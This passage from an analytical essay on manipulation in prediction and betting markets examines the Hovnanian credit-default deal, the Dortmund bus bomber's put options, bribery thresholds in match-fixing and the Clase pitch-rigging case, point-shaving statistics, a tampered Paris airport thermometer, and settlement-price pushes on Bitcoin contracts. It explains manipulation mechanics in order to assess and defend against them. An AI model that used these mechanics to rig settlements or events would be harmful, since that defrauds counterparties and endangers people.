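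*Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2018) describes the deal. Hovnanian had to refinance bonds due in 2019 and had found few willing lenders. GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, offered it financing at below-market rates. In return, Hovnanian agreed to skip a $1.04 million interest payment on May 1, 2018, although it had the money to pay. A missed payment of $1 million was enough to trigger the swaps. A Hovnanian subsidiary was to buy the bonds on which the payment was due, so no outside lender would go unpaid.

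According to the law firm K&L Gates in *By Indirections Find Directions Out* (2018), GSO held $333 million of swaps that would pay if Hovnanian defaulted. A default alone would have earned GSO very little, because Hovnanian's existing bonds were trading at or above face value. GSO therefore arranged for Hovnanian both to default and to lower the swaps' settlement value by issuing a new 22-year bond at a low interest rate. Some observers expected that bond to trade at about 50 cents on the dollar, and at that price the swaps would have paid GSO about $166 million.

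GSO's other holdings show why an assessor has to count every position. It also owned $236 million of Hovnanian's bonds. If the company had collapsed and all its bonds had fallen to 50 cents on the dollar, GSO would have gained $166 million on the swaps and lost $118 million on the bonds, a net gain of about $48 million. The planned default would have paid the same on the swaps without the loss on the bonds. The court noted that the missed payment was far too small to put the rest of Hovnanian's debt into default.

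Hovnanian had no swaps, so a search for its bets on its own default would have found nothing. Its stake was the cheap financing, and the court found that the price of that financing reflected GSO's expected profit on the swaps. When the person who controls an outcome has no position on it, an assessor still needs to ask who does and what they could offer the person in control.

People on the other side can make offers too. Solus, a hedge fund, had sold $260.5 million of swaps on Hovnanian and would have lost about $130 million if they were triggered while the cheapest bond traded at 50 cents on the dollar. It offered Hovnanian a cheap loan, with a clause that would have put the company in default on that loan if the company triggered the swaps. Hovnanian decided that GSO's terms were better.

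Accounts differ on whether GSO already planned to intervene when it bought the swaps. The District Court found that GSO bought them in anticipation of the deal. K&L Gates, relying on public reports, says GSO built the position in early 2017 because it expected Hovnanian to default on $700 million of debt later that year, and that the swaps lost their value when Hovnanian refinanced. If K&L Gates is right, GSO started as a forecaster and looked for a way to change the outcome after its forecast failed. Any bet that is going badly carries this risk, because the holder has already spent the money and the contract, though nearly worthless on the market, still pays in full if the event happens.

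Solus sued, but in January 2018 the court refused to block the deal because Solus had not shown harm that money could not repair. In April, staff at the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, warned in their *Statement on Manufactured Credit Events* (2018) that such defaults may be market manipulation, because traders price swaps assuming that companies try to avoid default. Aitan Goelman, the CFTC's former head of enforcement, compared these defaults to match-fixing in *CFTC probed CDS market under last enforcement head*.

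Hovnanian skipped the payment on May 1 and made it on May 30, the day Solus settled with GSO and Hovnanian. Bloomberg (2018) reported that Hovnanian kept the financing and paid nothing in the settlement. GSO promised not to support any future default of this kind. Hovnanian, which controlled the outcome, therefore gained even though GSO's swaps did not pay.

### An outsider who bought a stake

GSO needed the company's consent, but someone with no relationship to a company can still buy a stake in its failure and then attack it. On April 11, 2017, a man bombed the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, a publicly traded German football club. The attack injured the player Marc Bartra and a police officer.

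Prosecutors said the man had bought 15,000 put options on the club's shares that day with a consumer loan, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price falls. Reuters' *Borussia Dortmund bus bomber gets 14-year prison sentence* gives the prosecutors' figure for what he paid, about 44,000 euros, while AFP's *German sentenced to 14 years for Dortmund football team bus bomb* (2018) puts it at about 26,000. He allegedly stood to gain more than half a million euros if the share price fell far enough, according to DW's *BVB bus attacker handed 14-year sentence* (2018). The shares rose after the attack. The court convicted him on 28 counts of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

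The price of a position can be a poor guide to the stake. In this case, the man hoped to gain between 11 and 19 times his outlay, depending on which report is right, and he had borrowed the money. An assessor who looked at his savings, or at what he spent, would have badly underestimated what he thought he could win. The size of the stake also doesn't indicate how much harm an agent might do. He was prepared to risk the lives of everyone on the bus for half a million euros, a small sum for a listed company.

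Hanson wrote in his 2006 chapter in Hahn and Tetlock that he knew of nobody who had used financial markets to profit from such an attack. Some people suspected that the September 11 attacks and the 1982 poisonings of Tylenol, a painkiller, were partly meant to profit from falling share prices. A thorough study of the September 11 attacks found nothing suspicious, and no trades came to light in the Tylenol case. The Dortmund bomber clearly tried to profit this way, but he didn't.

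Hanson contrasts this record with life insurance, where people have murdered to collect on policies they bought for that purpose. One person can buy a large policy on someone's life and directly cause the death that triggers the payout. An attack on a company moves its share price far less reliably.

### What keeps stakes small

The size of the position an agent can build depends first on how many people will take the other side. In a thin market, buying pushes the price up quickly, so each contract earns less than the one before. Suppose the launch contract trades at 62 cents and every 100 contracts bought raise the price by 1 cent. An employee who can make a delay certain will keep buying until the price reaches $1, which takes 3,800 contracts. The first contract earns 38 cents and the last earns nothing, so the average is 19 cents and the total is $722. If causing the delay costs $1,000,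 an employee who starts without a position will lose money by doing it.

A deeper market raises this ceiling in proportion.

| Contracts needed to move the price by 1 cent | Contracts bought by the time the price reaches $1 | Maximum profit before the cost of intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,800 | $722 |
| 500 | 19,000 | $3,610 |
| 5,000 | 190,000 | $36,100 |

In general, if it takes m contracts to move the price by 1 cent, forcing an event that trades at price p earns at most 50 × m × (1 − p)² dollars. In Hanson's shared Brier market with a scale S of $100, two contracts move the price by 1 cent, so the formula gives the $14.44 that forcing the delay earned. A principal who runs such a market therefore sets the ceiling on the stake by choosing S. Lowering S reduces the ceiling but also gives forecasters less reason to do research.

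The ceiling applies to an agent that buys all at once. An agent that buys a little each day for a month may find new sellers each time, and can build a much larger position at a similar average price. It may also hold positions in other markets that depend on the same event.

Limits on positions can cap the stake directly. Traders on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a long-running academic platform for betting on elections, can invest between $5 and $500, according to another chapter in Hahn and Tetlock. But the stake can still vary under a cap on money, because the same budget buys more contracts on a long shot than on an even bet. A limit on the number of contracts would cap the stake at the same level for both.

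Hanson proposes setting the limit according to what the trader already has at stake. In his example, an employee would gain $200 worth of professional reputation if a project finished on time, and the company thinks a $100 stake in finishing on time is enough to prevent sabotage. The employee can then safely buy contracts that pay up to $100 if the project is late, because this leaves a $100 stake in finishing on time. An employee who starts with no stake cannot safely buy any of these contracts, so Hanson suggests that the company first pay a bonus for finishing on time and then let the employee trade against it. For this to work, the company must know about all of the employee's accounts and any friends who hold positions on the employee's behalf.

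A large position also attracts attention. The Irish Times' *Borussia Dortmund bus was bombed to cash in on shares* reported that investigators briefly suspected Islamist terrorism, until the man's bank contacted them about the options. Banks and brokers in Germany routinely report suspicious trades. BaFin, the country's financial regulator, received 2,830 such reports in 2017, up from 1,274 the year before, according to its *Market abuse analysis*. Most concerned alleged manipulation, and about a fifth involved warrants, which resemble options.

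The chance of being caught, d in the break-even condition, therefore tends to rise with N. Doubling a position then less than doubles the expected profit, and past some point a larger position makes intervening less attractive. But attention deters an agent only if a penalty follows. In November 2017, lawyers for a group of other investment funds wrote to Hovnanian about the planned default, and Bloomberg News described it two days later. GSO and Hovnanian announced the deal the next month anyway, probably because they expected it to be legal.

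### Whether small markets add to existing incentives

Hanson argued in 2006 that critics of prediction markets should judge them by whether they would make foul play worse than it already was under other institutions. Anyone able to damage a large company could already bet against its shares or extort money from it. Prediction markets were very thin compared with financial markets, so they were poor places to bet on sabotage. He concluded that sabotage was not a concern where the stakes were too small to pay for it. He made an exception for markets on small events that individuals could influence directly.

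Prediction markets as a whole are no longer thin. Trading on US-regulated platforms exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to Macey and Enriques. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* reports that combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026.

These totals can be far larger than the sum that anyone stands to win, because volume counts a contract again each time it changes hands. They are also spread over many events. The number of contracts listed on the regulated platforms grew from about 220 in all of 2021 to more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone. Macey and Enriques still think that prediction markets have too little liquidity for businesses to use them to insure against risks, and that businesses use ordinary futures and options instead. Hanson's point about thin markets may therefore still hold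 for many individual contracts.

If growth made the launch market five times as deep, the most an employee could earn by forcing a delay would rise from $722 to $3,610. The cost of holding up a component would stay the same, so an intervention that cost $1,000 would become profitable.

The growth in the number of contracts probably matters more, because it brings in the small events Hanson worried about. Many people had large stakes in US presidential elections long before they could bet on them through Kalshi, and even a large market adds only a little to those stakes. But before mention markets existed, hardly anyone could have made money from whether Brian Armstrong said "Web3" on an earnings call, so the small market on his words created almost all of the incentive. The same may be true of a minor sports match, where a player who takes a bribe can gain more from a bet than from winning.

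An assessor should therefore compare a new market with what the people who control the event already stand to gain or lose from it, and with what it would cost them to act. Even a small market can make it worthwhile to change the outcome. In a typical five-minute period, only about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on the price of Bitcoin changed hands on Polymarket, compared with $3.15 million of trading in Bitcoin itself on the largest exchange. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* nevertheless found that traders were moving the price of Bitcoin to win those contracts.

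## Measuring the cost of moving the event: match-fixing

An outsider who wants to change a sports result usually has to pay a player. In match-fixing, the cost c in the break-even condition is therefore mostly a bribe, and the smallest bribe that will work depends on what the player stands to lose.

### The smallest bribe a player will accept

In *Say It Ain't So*, Forrest, McHale and McAuley (2008) treat match-fixers as people who weigh the betting gains from manipulating a game against the costs. Rodenberg, in *The Sports Bribery Act*, gives a formula for what the athlete stands to gain or lose. In it, the athlete gains if the fix works and isn't exposed, gains nothing if it fails, and loses money and reputation if it is exposed.

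A simpler version in dollars is enough here. Suppose a fixer offers a player a bribe b. With probability d, someone catches the player, who then loses the bribe and pays a penalty F, which consists mostly of future earnings. The player also gives up V, the value of playing honestly. V includes any bonus for winning, the pleasure of winning and any distaste for cheating. Accepting the bribe pays when

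(1 − d)b > dF + V,

so the smallest acceptable bribe is (dF + V)/(1 − d).

Two hypothetical footballers each have four years left to play, and both think they would have a 5 percent chance of getting caught if they fixed a match. One plays in a lower division for $30,000 a year and could earn $25,000 in another job. The other is a star who earns $4 million a year and could earn $50,000 elsewhere. A lifetime ban would therefore cost the first player $20,000 and the star $15.8 million.

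| | Lower-division player | Star |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty if caught (F) | $20,000 | $15,800,000 |
| Expected penalty (dF) | $1,000 | $790,000 |
| Value of playing honestly (V) | $500 | $10,000 |
| Smallest acceptable bribe | $1,579 | $842,105 |

Suppose that either player could raise his team's chance of losing from 50 to 80 percent, and that the fixer can buy contracts for 50 cents that pay $1 if the team loses. The fix raises each contract's expected value by 30 cents. Leaving aside the risk of punishment, the fixer must bet about $2,600 to break even on the lower-division match and about $1.4 million to break even on the star's match.

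The most vulnerable matches are therefore those with a lot of betting and badly paid players. Forrest's *The Threat to Football from Betting-Related Corruption* places the highest risks in Europe's lower-tier competitions for this reason. Most of the money on the other side of those bets comes from largely unregulated Asian betting markets.

Current salary is only a rough guide to F, because a ban takes away future earnings and a player in his last season has little left to lose. *Point-Shaving and Policy Failure* cites data suggesting that college basketball players become more willing to manipulate scores as they age, and that the threat of losing their eligibility to play often fails to deter them. The economist Shane Sanders has proposed athletic scholarships that the college could convert retroactively, so that older players would still have something to lose.

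Criminal penalties have historically added little to dF in professional team sports. Rodenberg counted only 16 reported court decisions under the Sports Bribery Act in the 50 years after Congress passed it in 1964. None involved a professional team sport, and horse racing came up most often.

### What makes an event cheap to fix

Each extra participant in a fix is another person the fixer has to bribe and another who might talk. If a fix needs five players and each has an independent 5 percent chance of giving it away, the chance that at least one does is 23 percent.

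Fixing a single pitch in baseball takes one person. Sportsbooks take bets on whether a given pitch will be a strike or a ball (a pitch outside the strike zone that the batter doesn't swing at), and on how fast it will be. Major League Baseball (MLB), in a statement reported by WOKV, described these as one-off events that a single player can determine and that may not affect the result of the game.

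That last feature keeps V low, because a pitcher who would never lose a game on purpose might well rig one pitch. On May 13, 2025, Emmanuel Clase, a relief pitcher for the Cleveland Guardians, opened the ninth inning with a slow pitch that bounced. Prosecutors later alleged that he had rigged it. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *A closer look at the pitches by Clase, Ortiz*, the batter struck out five pitches later and the Guardians won 2–0.

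A fix is also easier to hide when the act looks normal. Pitchers often miss the strike zone, so a deliberate ball is hard to distinguish from a bad throw. In one alleged fix, bettors won by wagering that a pitch Clase threw on May 19, 2023, would be faster than 94.95 miles per hour, and the law firm Troutman (2025) points out that he threw it at his average speed. A promise to throw his usual fast pitch would still have removed the bettors' uncertainty about whether he would choose a slower one.

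Underperforming is easier than overperforming. A basketball player needs skill and luck to score more than 20 points against opponents who are trying to stop him, but he can score fewer by leaving the court. Former National Basketball Association (NBA) player Jontay Porter pleaded guilty in 2024 to taking himself out of games early so that his co-conspirators could win bets, according to News 12's *Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026).

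Finally, the fixer has to find someone who will take a large enough bet. *Widespread corruption in sports gambling* explains that local bookmakers generally turn down unusually large bets, so conspirators have to use legitimate casinos. The easiest events to fix often attract the least betting, which probably protects many of them.

### The baseball pitchers

On December 7, 2026, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Clase of conspiring with gamblers to rig pitches, finding him guilty on all charges, according to CBS News' *Guardians pitcher Emmanuel Clase found guilty of taking bribes* (2026). The jury convicted his teammate Luis Ortiz of conspiring to launder money but acquitted him of the other charges, two of fraud conspiracy and one of conspiring to influence games by bribery. The trial covered 20 pitches, 18 by Clase and two by Ortiz.

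The sums below remain allegations, because a conspiracy verdict does not confirm every payment that prosecutors described. They come mainly from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025). Prosecutors alleged that Clase began agreeing on pitches with a bettor in May 2023, and that a group of bettors then placed more than a hundred wagers on his pitches. Their largest listed win on a single pitch was about $58,000, in June 2023. The bettors allegedly won at least $450,000 in total on the two pitchers, and prosecutors had raised that figure to $460,000 by the trial.

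A superseding indictment in February 2026 added a middleman as a defendant but no new charges against the pitchers. It cited 15 rigged pitches by Clase, including one in a 2024 playoff game, according to CBS Sports' *Guardians closer Emmanuel Clase participated in rigged pitch scheme during playoff game*. Bettors won about $4,000 on that pitch, News 5 Cleveland reported. On at least three other occasions, Clase allegedly planned to throw a ball instead of a strike but never got into the game.

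The defendants argued that they had at most broken the sportsbooks' house rules. Judge Matsumoto rejected that argument in September (*Memorandum and Order*, 2026), holding that the alleged scheme to take the sportsbooks' money by deception was enough for a charge of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, even if the bettors made no false statement when placing their bets.

The indictment gives nearly all the information needed to apply the break-even condition to Ortiz's two pitches. The profits below assume that the payouts include the bettors' returned stakes.

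| | June 15, 2025 | June 27, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount bet on a ball | $13,000 | $18,000 |
| Payout | $26,000 | $37,000 |
| Profit before bribes | $13,000 | $19,000 |
| Alleged bribes to both pitchers | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| Profit after bribes | $3,000 | $5,000 |

The alleged bribes took about three-quarters of the profit. The first bet was equivalent to 26,000 contracts at 50 cents each. If the bettors owed the bribe even when they lost, they needed the pitch to be a ball at least 88 percent of the time to break even.

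A pitcher cannot fully guarantee that a pitch will be a ball. One of the bettors had earlier used eight of Clase's pitches in combined bets, and about seven came out as planned. On the eighth, the batter swung at a pitch outside the strike zone, which made it a strike, and two bettors lost about $4,000. Eight pitches are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, but at seven out of eight, or 88 percent, bribes of this size may have left the bettors with almost no expected profit.

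Clase's side of the deal is harder to explain. He had a five-year, $20 million contract, or about $4 million a year, and allegedly received $5,000 for arranging the first of Ortiz's pitches. If V was zero and getting caught would cost him only one year's pay, the $5,000 would be worth taking only if he thought the chance of getting caught was below about 1 in 800. With the $15.8 million penalty from the footballer example, the chance would have to be below 1 in 3,000.

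Perhaps Clase thought so, since many honest pitches miss the strike zone. But money may not have been his main motive. Prosecutors said the scheme began when a longtime friend from the Dominican Republic came to live with him. According to the indictment, Clase began requesting bribes around April 2025, nearly two years after the first rigged pitch. Prosecutors also alleged, however, that he profited from the bets at times. If he was partly doing a friend a favor, b should include the value he placed on that favor as well as the cash.

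An assessor who looked only for badly paid players would have missed him. High pay raises F, but it deters only players who believe they have a real chance of getting caught.

### Limits on single-play bets

The day after prosecutors unsealed the first indictment, MLB (2025) announced that its authorized sportsbooks would cap bets on single pitches at $200. They would also exclude these bets from parlays, which are combined bets that pay only if every part wins. The sportsbooks that adopted the rule cover more than 98 percent of the US betting market.

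The cap doesn't make a pitch harder to rig, but it reduces what a fixer can win on it. At even odds, a $200 bet wins $200, so the fixer needs 50 winning bets to cover a $10,000 bribe. The bettors allegedly staked $13,000 on June 15, which would take 65 bets under the cap. A fixer could recruit more people to place the bets, but each recruit would want a share of the winnings and might reveal the scheme.

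The ban on parlays stops bettors from using them to get around the cap. At even odds, a $200 parlay on two rigged pitches makes a profit of $600, and one on three rigged pitches makes $1,400. If only one pitch is rigged and the odds on the other parts are fair, the parlay can still pay a lot, but its expected profit is $200, the same as on a single bet.

The NBA followed in October 2026. *NBA Bars Same-Player Under Parlays and Opening Tip Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the league acted through its commercial agreements with sportsbooks rather than through a state rule. An "under" is a bet that a player will fall short of a set number, such as 20 points or five rebounds. A player who leaves a game early can make all the unders on his performance win at once, so combining them in a parlay multiplies the payout from a single act.

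Baseball's players' union wanted to go further than a cap. It told three members of Congress that it had proposed lobbying with MLB against bets and event contracts on in-game performance, but that the league had balked (Tupikova 2026, *The MLB Players Union Says the League Balked at Banning Player Props*). Macey and Enriques would also bar exchanges from listing contracts whose outcome one participant can control.

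### Estimating how common fixing is from scores

The baseball case shows what one fix allegedly cost, but not how many other fixes there are. The best-known attempt to measure that is *Point Shaving* (Wolfers, 2006), a study of American college basketball.

For each game, bookmakers set a point spread, the number of points by which the favorite must win for a bet on it to pay. If a team is favored by 14 points and wins by 10, people who bet on the underdog collect. Point shaving means deliberately winning by less than the spread. A corrupt player on a strong team can miss a few shots, earn a bribe and still win the game, so he gives up very little V.

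Justin Wolfers, an economist then at the University of Pennsylvania, examined 44,120 games played between 1989 and 2005. He assumed that, without corruption, a favorite's winning margins would fall symmetrically around the spread. A team favored by 14 points should then win by 1 to 13 points about as often as it wins by 15 to 27. Point shaving would move some games from the higher range into the lower one, mainly for strong favorites, who can give points away and still win.

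Strong favorites fell just short of the spread too often. The University of Illinois' *No Foul* (2006) puts the excess at about 6 percent for a 14-point favorite. Wolfers concluded that about 6 percent of teams favored by 12 points or more had manipulated their performance. Most games do not have such a strong favorite, so his estimate for all games was about 1 percent, or more than 400 games in the sample. In the KSUT interview *Economist Claims to Have Evidence of Point Shaving* (2006), Wolfers said the method can show that a problem exists but not which games or teams are corrupt.

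#### The innocent explanation

Bernhardt and Heston (2010), in *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, found a different reason for the pattern. Teams try to win, and nobody on the court earns anything for beating the spread. A team that leads by 16 points with a few minutes left can hold the ball longer before each shot. Both teams then have less time to score, so the lead is safer but tends to stop growing, and strong favorites often finish a little below the spread.

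To separate this explanation from corruption, Bernhardt and Heston looked for the pattern in games where shaving was implausible. They used changes in the spread before the game, because gamblers who have bribed a favorite will bet on the underdog, which should push the spread down. They also examined games for which bookmakers offered no spread. Similar patterns appeared where shaving was implausible. The games without a spread are the strongest evidence against Wolfers's estimate, because nobody had a motive to shave points when there was no spread to bet against.

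Jesse Gregory (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Do basketball scoring patterns reflect illegal point shaving or optimal in-game adjustments* by modeling how teams search for scoring opportunities when they care only about winning. Gregory estimated the model from play-by-play records of the first halves of college games. The final margins it produced matched the pattern that others had cited as evidence of point shaving.

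The assumption of symmetry has another weakness. Gamblers like to bet on favorites, so bookmakers may set the spread slightly too high. Borghesi, Paul and Weinbach, in *Totals Markets as Evidence Against Widespread Point Shaving*, examined bets on the total number of points in a game, where gamblers strongly prefer to bet on a high score. Bookmakers raise the line to profit from this, and totals land just under the line more often than just over it. If bookmakers raise point spreads in the same way, favorites will fall just short of the spread more often than they narrowly beat it, even without corruption.

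Some later evidence supports Wolfers. Diemer and Leeds (2010), in *Point Shaving in NCAA Basketball*, found that the statistical signs of shaving grew with the incentive to shave and were not significant in post-season games, where they argue the incentive is weaker. The innocent explanation predicts that the pattern should continue in the post-season, since teams surely still want to win. But there are far fewer post-season games, so a real effect could easily fail to reach significance. *Failing to Cover* found that margins cluster on both sides of the result expected without corruption, which would fit a mixture of favorites who win by too little and underdogs who lose by too much.

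The pattern holds up against these objections, but the 1 percent estimate does not. Innocent strategy and shaded spreads can each produce an excess of near misses, and nobody has shown how much of the excess is due to corruption. The estimate is also not a safe upper limit on all fixing, since the test would miss a player who rigs a bet on the first half or on his own score. According to *A case study in sports law analytics*, most later research contradicted Wolfers. The sumo study had stronger evidence, because the pattern of wins reversed when the same wrestlers next met.

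Wolfers's estimate has nevertheless lasted. *Point-Shaving and Policy Failure* cites researchers who estimate that more than 30 games a year are corrupt in the top division of men's college basketball. Wolfers's 1 percent comes to about 28 games a season over his 16-season sample, so the newer figure may be his estimate repeated.

College players have shaved points, most famously at Boston College in 1978. A federal gambling investigation that became public in October 2025 reportedly also covered college basketball (University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2025). Heston then repeated that the scoring data do not support claims of widespread corruption. Those data do not rule out a handful of corrupt games among thousands, because the method cannot detect so few.

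### What betting alerts can show

Sportsbooks and monitoring companies also look for signs of fixing in the bets. A sudden run of large bets on an obscure event, or bets from several new accounts on the same pitch, can trigger an alert.

An alert may have exposed the baseball scheme. TSN's *MLB, sportsbooks agree to establish limit on pitch bets amid gambling scandal* reports that unusual betting was detected on individual pitches by Ortiz in two games in June 2025. Prosecutors say bettors had by then been winning money on Clase's pitches for two years. Monitoring can therefore miss a long series of fixes, particularly if bettors spread small sums over several accounts.

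The case also shows why a betting alert is not proof against a player. The reported alerts concerned Ortiz's pitches, but the jury acquitted him of the bribery and fraud conspiracies. His lawyer told jurors that none of the 20,000 exhibits showed him communicating with a bettor. The evidence against Clase included text messages and testimony from gamblers who had bet on his tips. Unusual betting may also come from people who have learned about an injury or are copying someone else's large bet.

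The number of alerts is an even weaker guide to how common fixing is. The two cases below use invented figures for a monitor that watches 100,000 matches and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the honest ones.

| Matches that are fixed | Fixes that trigger an alert | Correct alerts | False alerts | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 495 | 895 |
| 2,000 | 20% | 400 | 490 | 890 |

The monitor would report almost the same number of alerts in both cases, although one contains twice as much fixing. More than half of the alerts would be false. To estimate the number of fixed matches, an analyst would need to know what share of fixes trigger an alert. The analyst cannot get that share from court cases, because they include only discovered fixes.

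A rise in alerts is just as ambiguous, since it could result from more fixing, more betting, or monitors gaining access to more sportsbooks. Monitors may never see bets placed in the unregulated Asian markets that Forrest describes.

Alerts are more useful for estimating d, the chance of getting caught, when the monitor can test itself. A sportsbook could add simulated bets like the June 2025 wagers to its records and count how many its analysts flag. If they flagged one in ten, a fixer who rigged 18 pitches in the same way would have an 85 percent chance of triggering at least one alert, assuming each pitch is an independent test. The fixer's risk of punishment would still be lower, because investigators would have to follow up the alert and find evidence of an agreement.

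## Measuring the cost of moving the record: settlement prices and sensors

A bettor can sometimes change only the measurement that determines a contract's payout, instead of bribing a player to change the event itself. This is often much cheaper, because a measurement usually covers one place and one moment, while what it represents may extend over a whole city or a whole day.

### A thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

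Polymarket lists contracts on each day's highest temperature in Paris. Until April 2026 it settled them on readings from an automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the readings suddenly jumped by 4 degrees Celsius on the evening of April 6 and by 5 degrees on the evening of April 15, setting the day's high both times. On the second evening, the temperature had peaked at 18.8 degrees and was falling when the reading rose from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees in 12 minutes. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that the day's high would not be 18 degrees.

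Someone with a heat source and a way to reach a temperature sensor can raise its reading without warming the whole of Paris by 5 degrees for an evening, which nobody can do. Météo-France, the national weather agency, filed a police complaint about tampering. It told DL News that it had physical findings on one of its instruments as well as the odd data. It did not say publicly who was responsible or how they did it. A popular theory is that someone used a hair dryer, but Newswav says this is unverified.

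The two days' contracts attracted about $1.4 million in bets, more than double the usual volume on each day. The possible harm extended well beyond the bettors, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the same readings for takeoffs and landings.

The false record did not last long. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather insurance for clients at the airport, noticed that the humidity had plunged as the temperature spiked, and traders questioned the readings on a weather forum. But the platform's data still showed the trader's winnings, so exposing a false record protects the other bettors only if it happens before the contract pays.

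On April 19, Polymarket switched to a station at another Paris airport, Le Bourget, but a cheat still had to tamper with only one sensor. Using the median reading from three stations would make cheating harder. Suppose the stations record highs of 18.5, 18.8 and 18.9 degrees, and someone heats the sensor that would have read 18.8 until it reads 21.9. The median rises by only 0.1 degrees, to 18.9, while the average rises by about one degree.

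In August 2026, Kalshi agreed to use The Weather Company's data to verify some of its weather markets. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) describes the weather as largely beyond people's control. The Paris case suggests that this is a reason to examine the instruments closely, since they are the only part a bettor can tamper with.

### Trading at a loss to move a settlement price

Many financial contracts also pay on a recorded number. A futures contract fixes the price of a later sale. Some futures require the seller to deliver the goods. Under cash settlement, one side instead pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the market price on the settlement date.

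Cash settlement makes a corner pointless, because nobody has to obtain the goods. Kumar and Seppi (1990; final version 1992) showed that it still allows another kind of manipulation. An investor with no special information first takes a futures position, then trades the underlying asset at settlement to move the price that determines the futures payoff. The investor expects to lose money on the second trade but to make more on the first.

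A simplified example shows why the loss can be worth taking. Suppose a trader holds futures on 1,000 ounces of a metal, and each ounce bought in the final minute raises the price by 1 cent. The trader buys 100 ounces, which raises the price by $1 and earns $1,000 on the futures. The trader pays an average of 50 cents per ounce above the old price, and so loses $50 on the metal if the price then returns to that level.

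More generally, if the trader holds futures on H ounces and each ounce bought raises the price by λ dollars, buying x ounces makes a profit of Hλx − λx²/2. The profit is largest at x = H, where it equals λH²/2. In the example, the trader would do best to buy 1,000 ounces, for a profit of $5,000. Doubling the futures position would quadruple the maximum profit.

The trader in the example doesn't need to dominate the metal market. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021) argues that the ability to manipulate depends on a willingness to absorb losses, and that traders with small market shares can move a published price index if they time their orders well. Investigators trained to look for profitable trades can easily misread these losses, which may be one reason so few enforcement cases have succeeded.

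In Kumar and Seppi's model, profits from manipulation fall to zero as the number of manipulators grows, although their trading still affects the market's liquidity. *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (Zhang, 2019) finds that when traders use cash-settled contracts to hedge, manipulation can leave all of them worse off.

Returning to physical delivery would solve only part of the problem. *Manipulation of Cash-Settled Futures Contracts* (Pirrong, 2001) proves that a designer can always make a delivery contract harder for a large buyer to corner than any given cash-settled one, but that the same contract is then easier for large sellers to manipulate.

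### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

The gain on an ordinary futures contract grows steadily as the price moves, whereas a binary contract on a price pays its full amount once the price crosses a threshold called the strike. A very small push can therefore be worth a lot when the price is already close to the strike.

On February 12, 2026, Polymarket opened trading in a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. A new period begins every five minutes, day and night. In half of these periods, Bitcoin moves by less than 0.066 percent, which is $66 on a price of $100,000. The contract is the subject of *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by David Dai, Ruizhe Jia and Shihao Yu.

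At first, the contract settled on a single price at the close, supplied by a data service called Chainlink. Chainlink combines prices from many exchanges and takes the middle value at two stages. A manipulator can still move the result by pushing the price on the largest exchange, Binance, because traders who profit from price gaps between exchanges keep prices nearly equal, and the change quickly spreads to the rest. Taking the middle value works much better for three thermometers in different places, because tampering with one doesn't change the readings of the others.

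#### When a push is worth its cost

Dai, Jia and Yu's model has two markets. In the spot market, where people trade the asset itself, an informed trader knows whether its true value is σ above or σ below the strike. Liquidity traders buy and sell at random. In the prediction market, each contract buyer is either another liquidity trader or a manipulator, who knows nothing about the asset's value. Each market has a market maker, who quotes prices and sees every order but not who sent it.

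First, someone buys the contract. Then one ordinary order arrives in the spot market, from the informed trader with probability π and from a liquidity trader otherwise. One more spot order can arrive just before settlement. If the manipulator bought the contract, the manipulator decides whether to place this last order. If someone else bought it, the last order is another ordinary one. The contract then pays according to whether the spot price, plus a little random noise, is above the strike.

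A manipulator who has bet that the price will end above the strike does nothing if the first spot order was a purchase, because the price is already above it. If the first order was a sale, the market maker lowers the price to σπ below the strike, where the contract pays nothing. Because a late purchase might come from the informed trader, the market maker would respond to one by raising the price back to the strike, where the contract pays half the time. The manipulator can therefore overpay by σπ for the asset to raise the contract's expected payoff from zero to 50 cents, which is profitable if σπ is less than 50 cents.

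The market maker knows that some late purchases are pushes, so it raises the price less than it otherwise would. This makes each push cheaper but less effective, and the manipulator does best by entering only occasionally. In one of the paper's numerical examples, where σ is 1, π is 0.3 and the noise is at most 0.1, the formulas imply that the manipulator enters about 4 percent of the time. Each push then costs about 27 cents and raises the expected payoff by about 37 cents.

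In the same example, ordinary contract buyers lose money because they pay 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 only 47 percent of the time. The market maker's suspicion hurts them even when no manipulator is present, because a genuine late purchase does less to bring the price back to the strike. The spot price also becomes less informative, although people who trade the asset get slightly better prices.

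#### Why a longer horizon helps

A push is pivotal if it changes which side wins. In the model, this is possible only when earlier purchases and sales of the asset nearly balance, which leaves the price close to the strike. A near balance becomes less likely as more orders arrive before the close, because random orders spread the price out and informed orders pull it toward the true value. If π is 0.3, the chances are as follows.

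| Ordinary orders before the last one | Chance that a push can be pivotal |
|---|---|
| 2 | 45.5% |
| 10 | 15.4% |
| 20 | 6.9% |
| 40 | 1.9% |

As the horizon lengthens, moving the price by a given amount gets no harder, but it becomes less likely to change the outcome, so the expected profit from doing it falls toward zero.

Dai, Jia and Yu tested this using Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract, which began trading in October 2025 under the same settlement rule. They measured net order flow on Binance, the dollar gap between purchases and sales, in the last ten seconds before each close. They compared it with the flow earlier in the same period and with the pattern before any of these contracts existed. The fifteen-minute contract raised the late flow by about 7 percent, and the five-minute contract raised it by about 50 percent.

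### The last ten seconds

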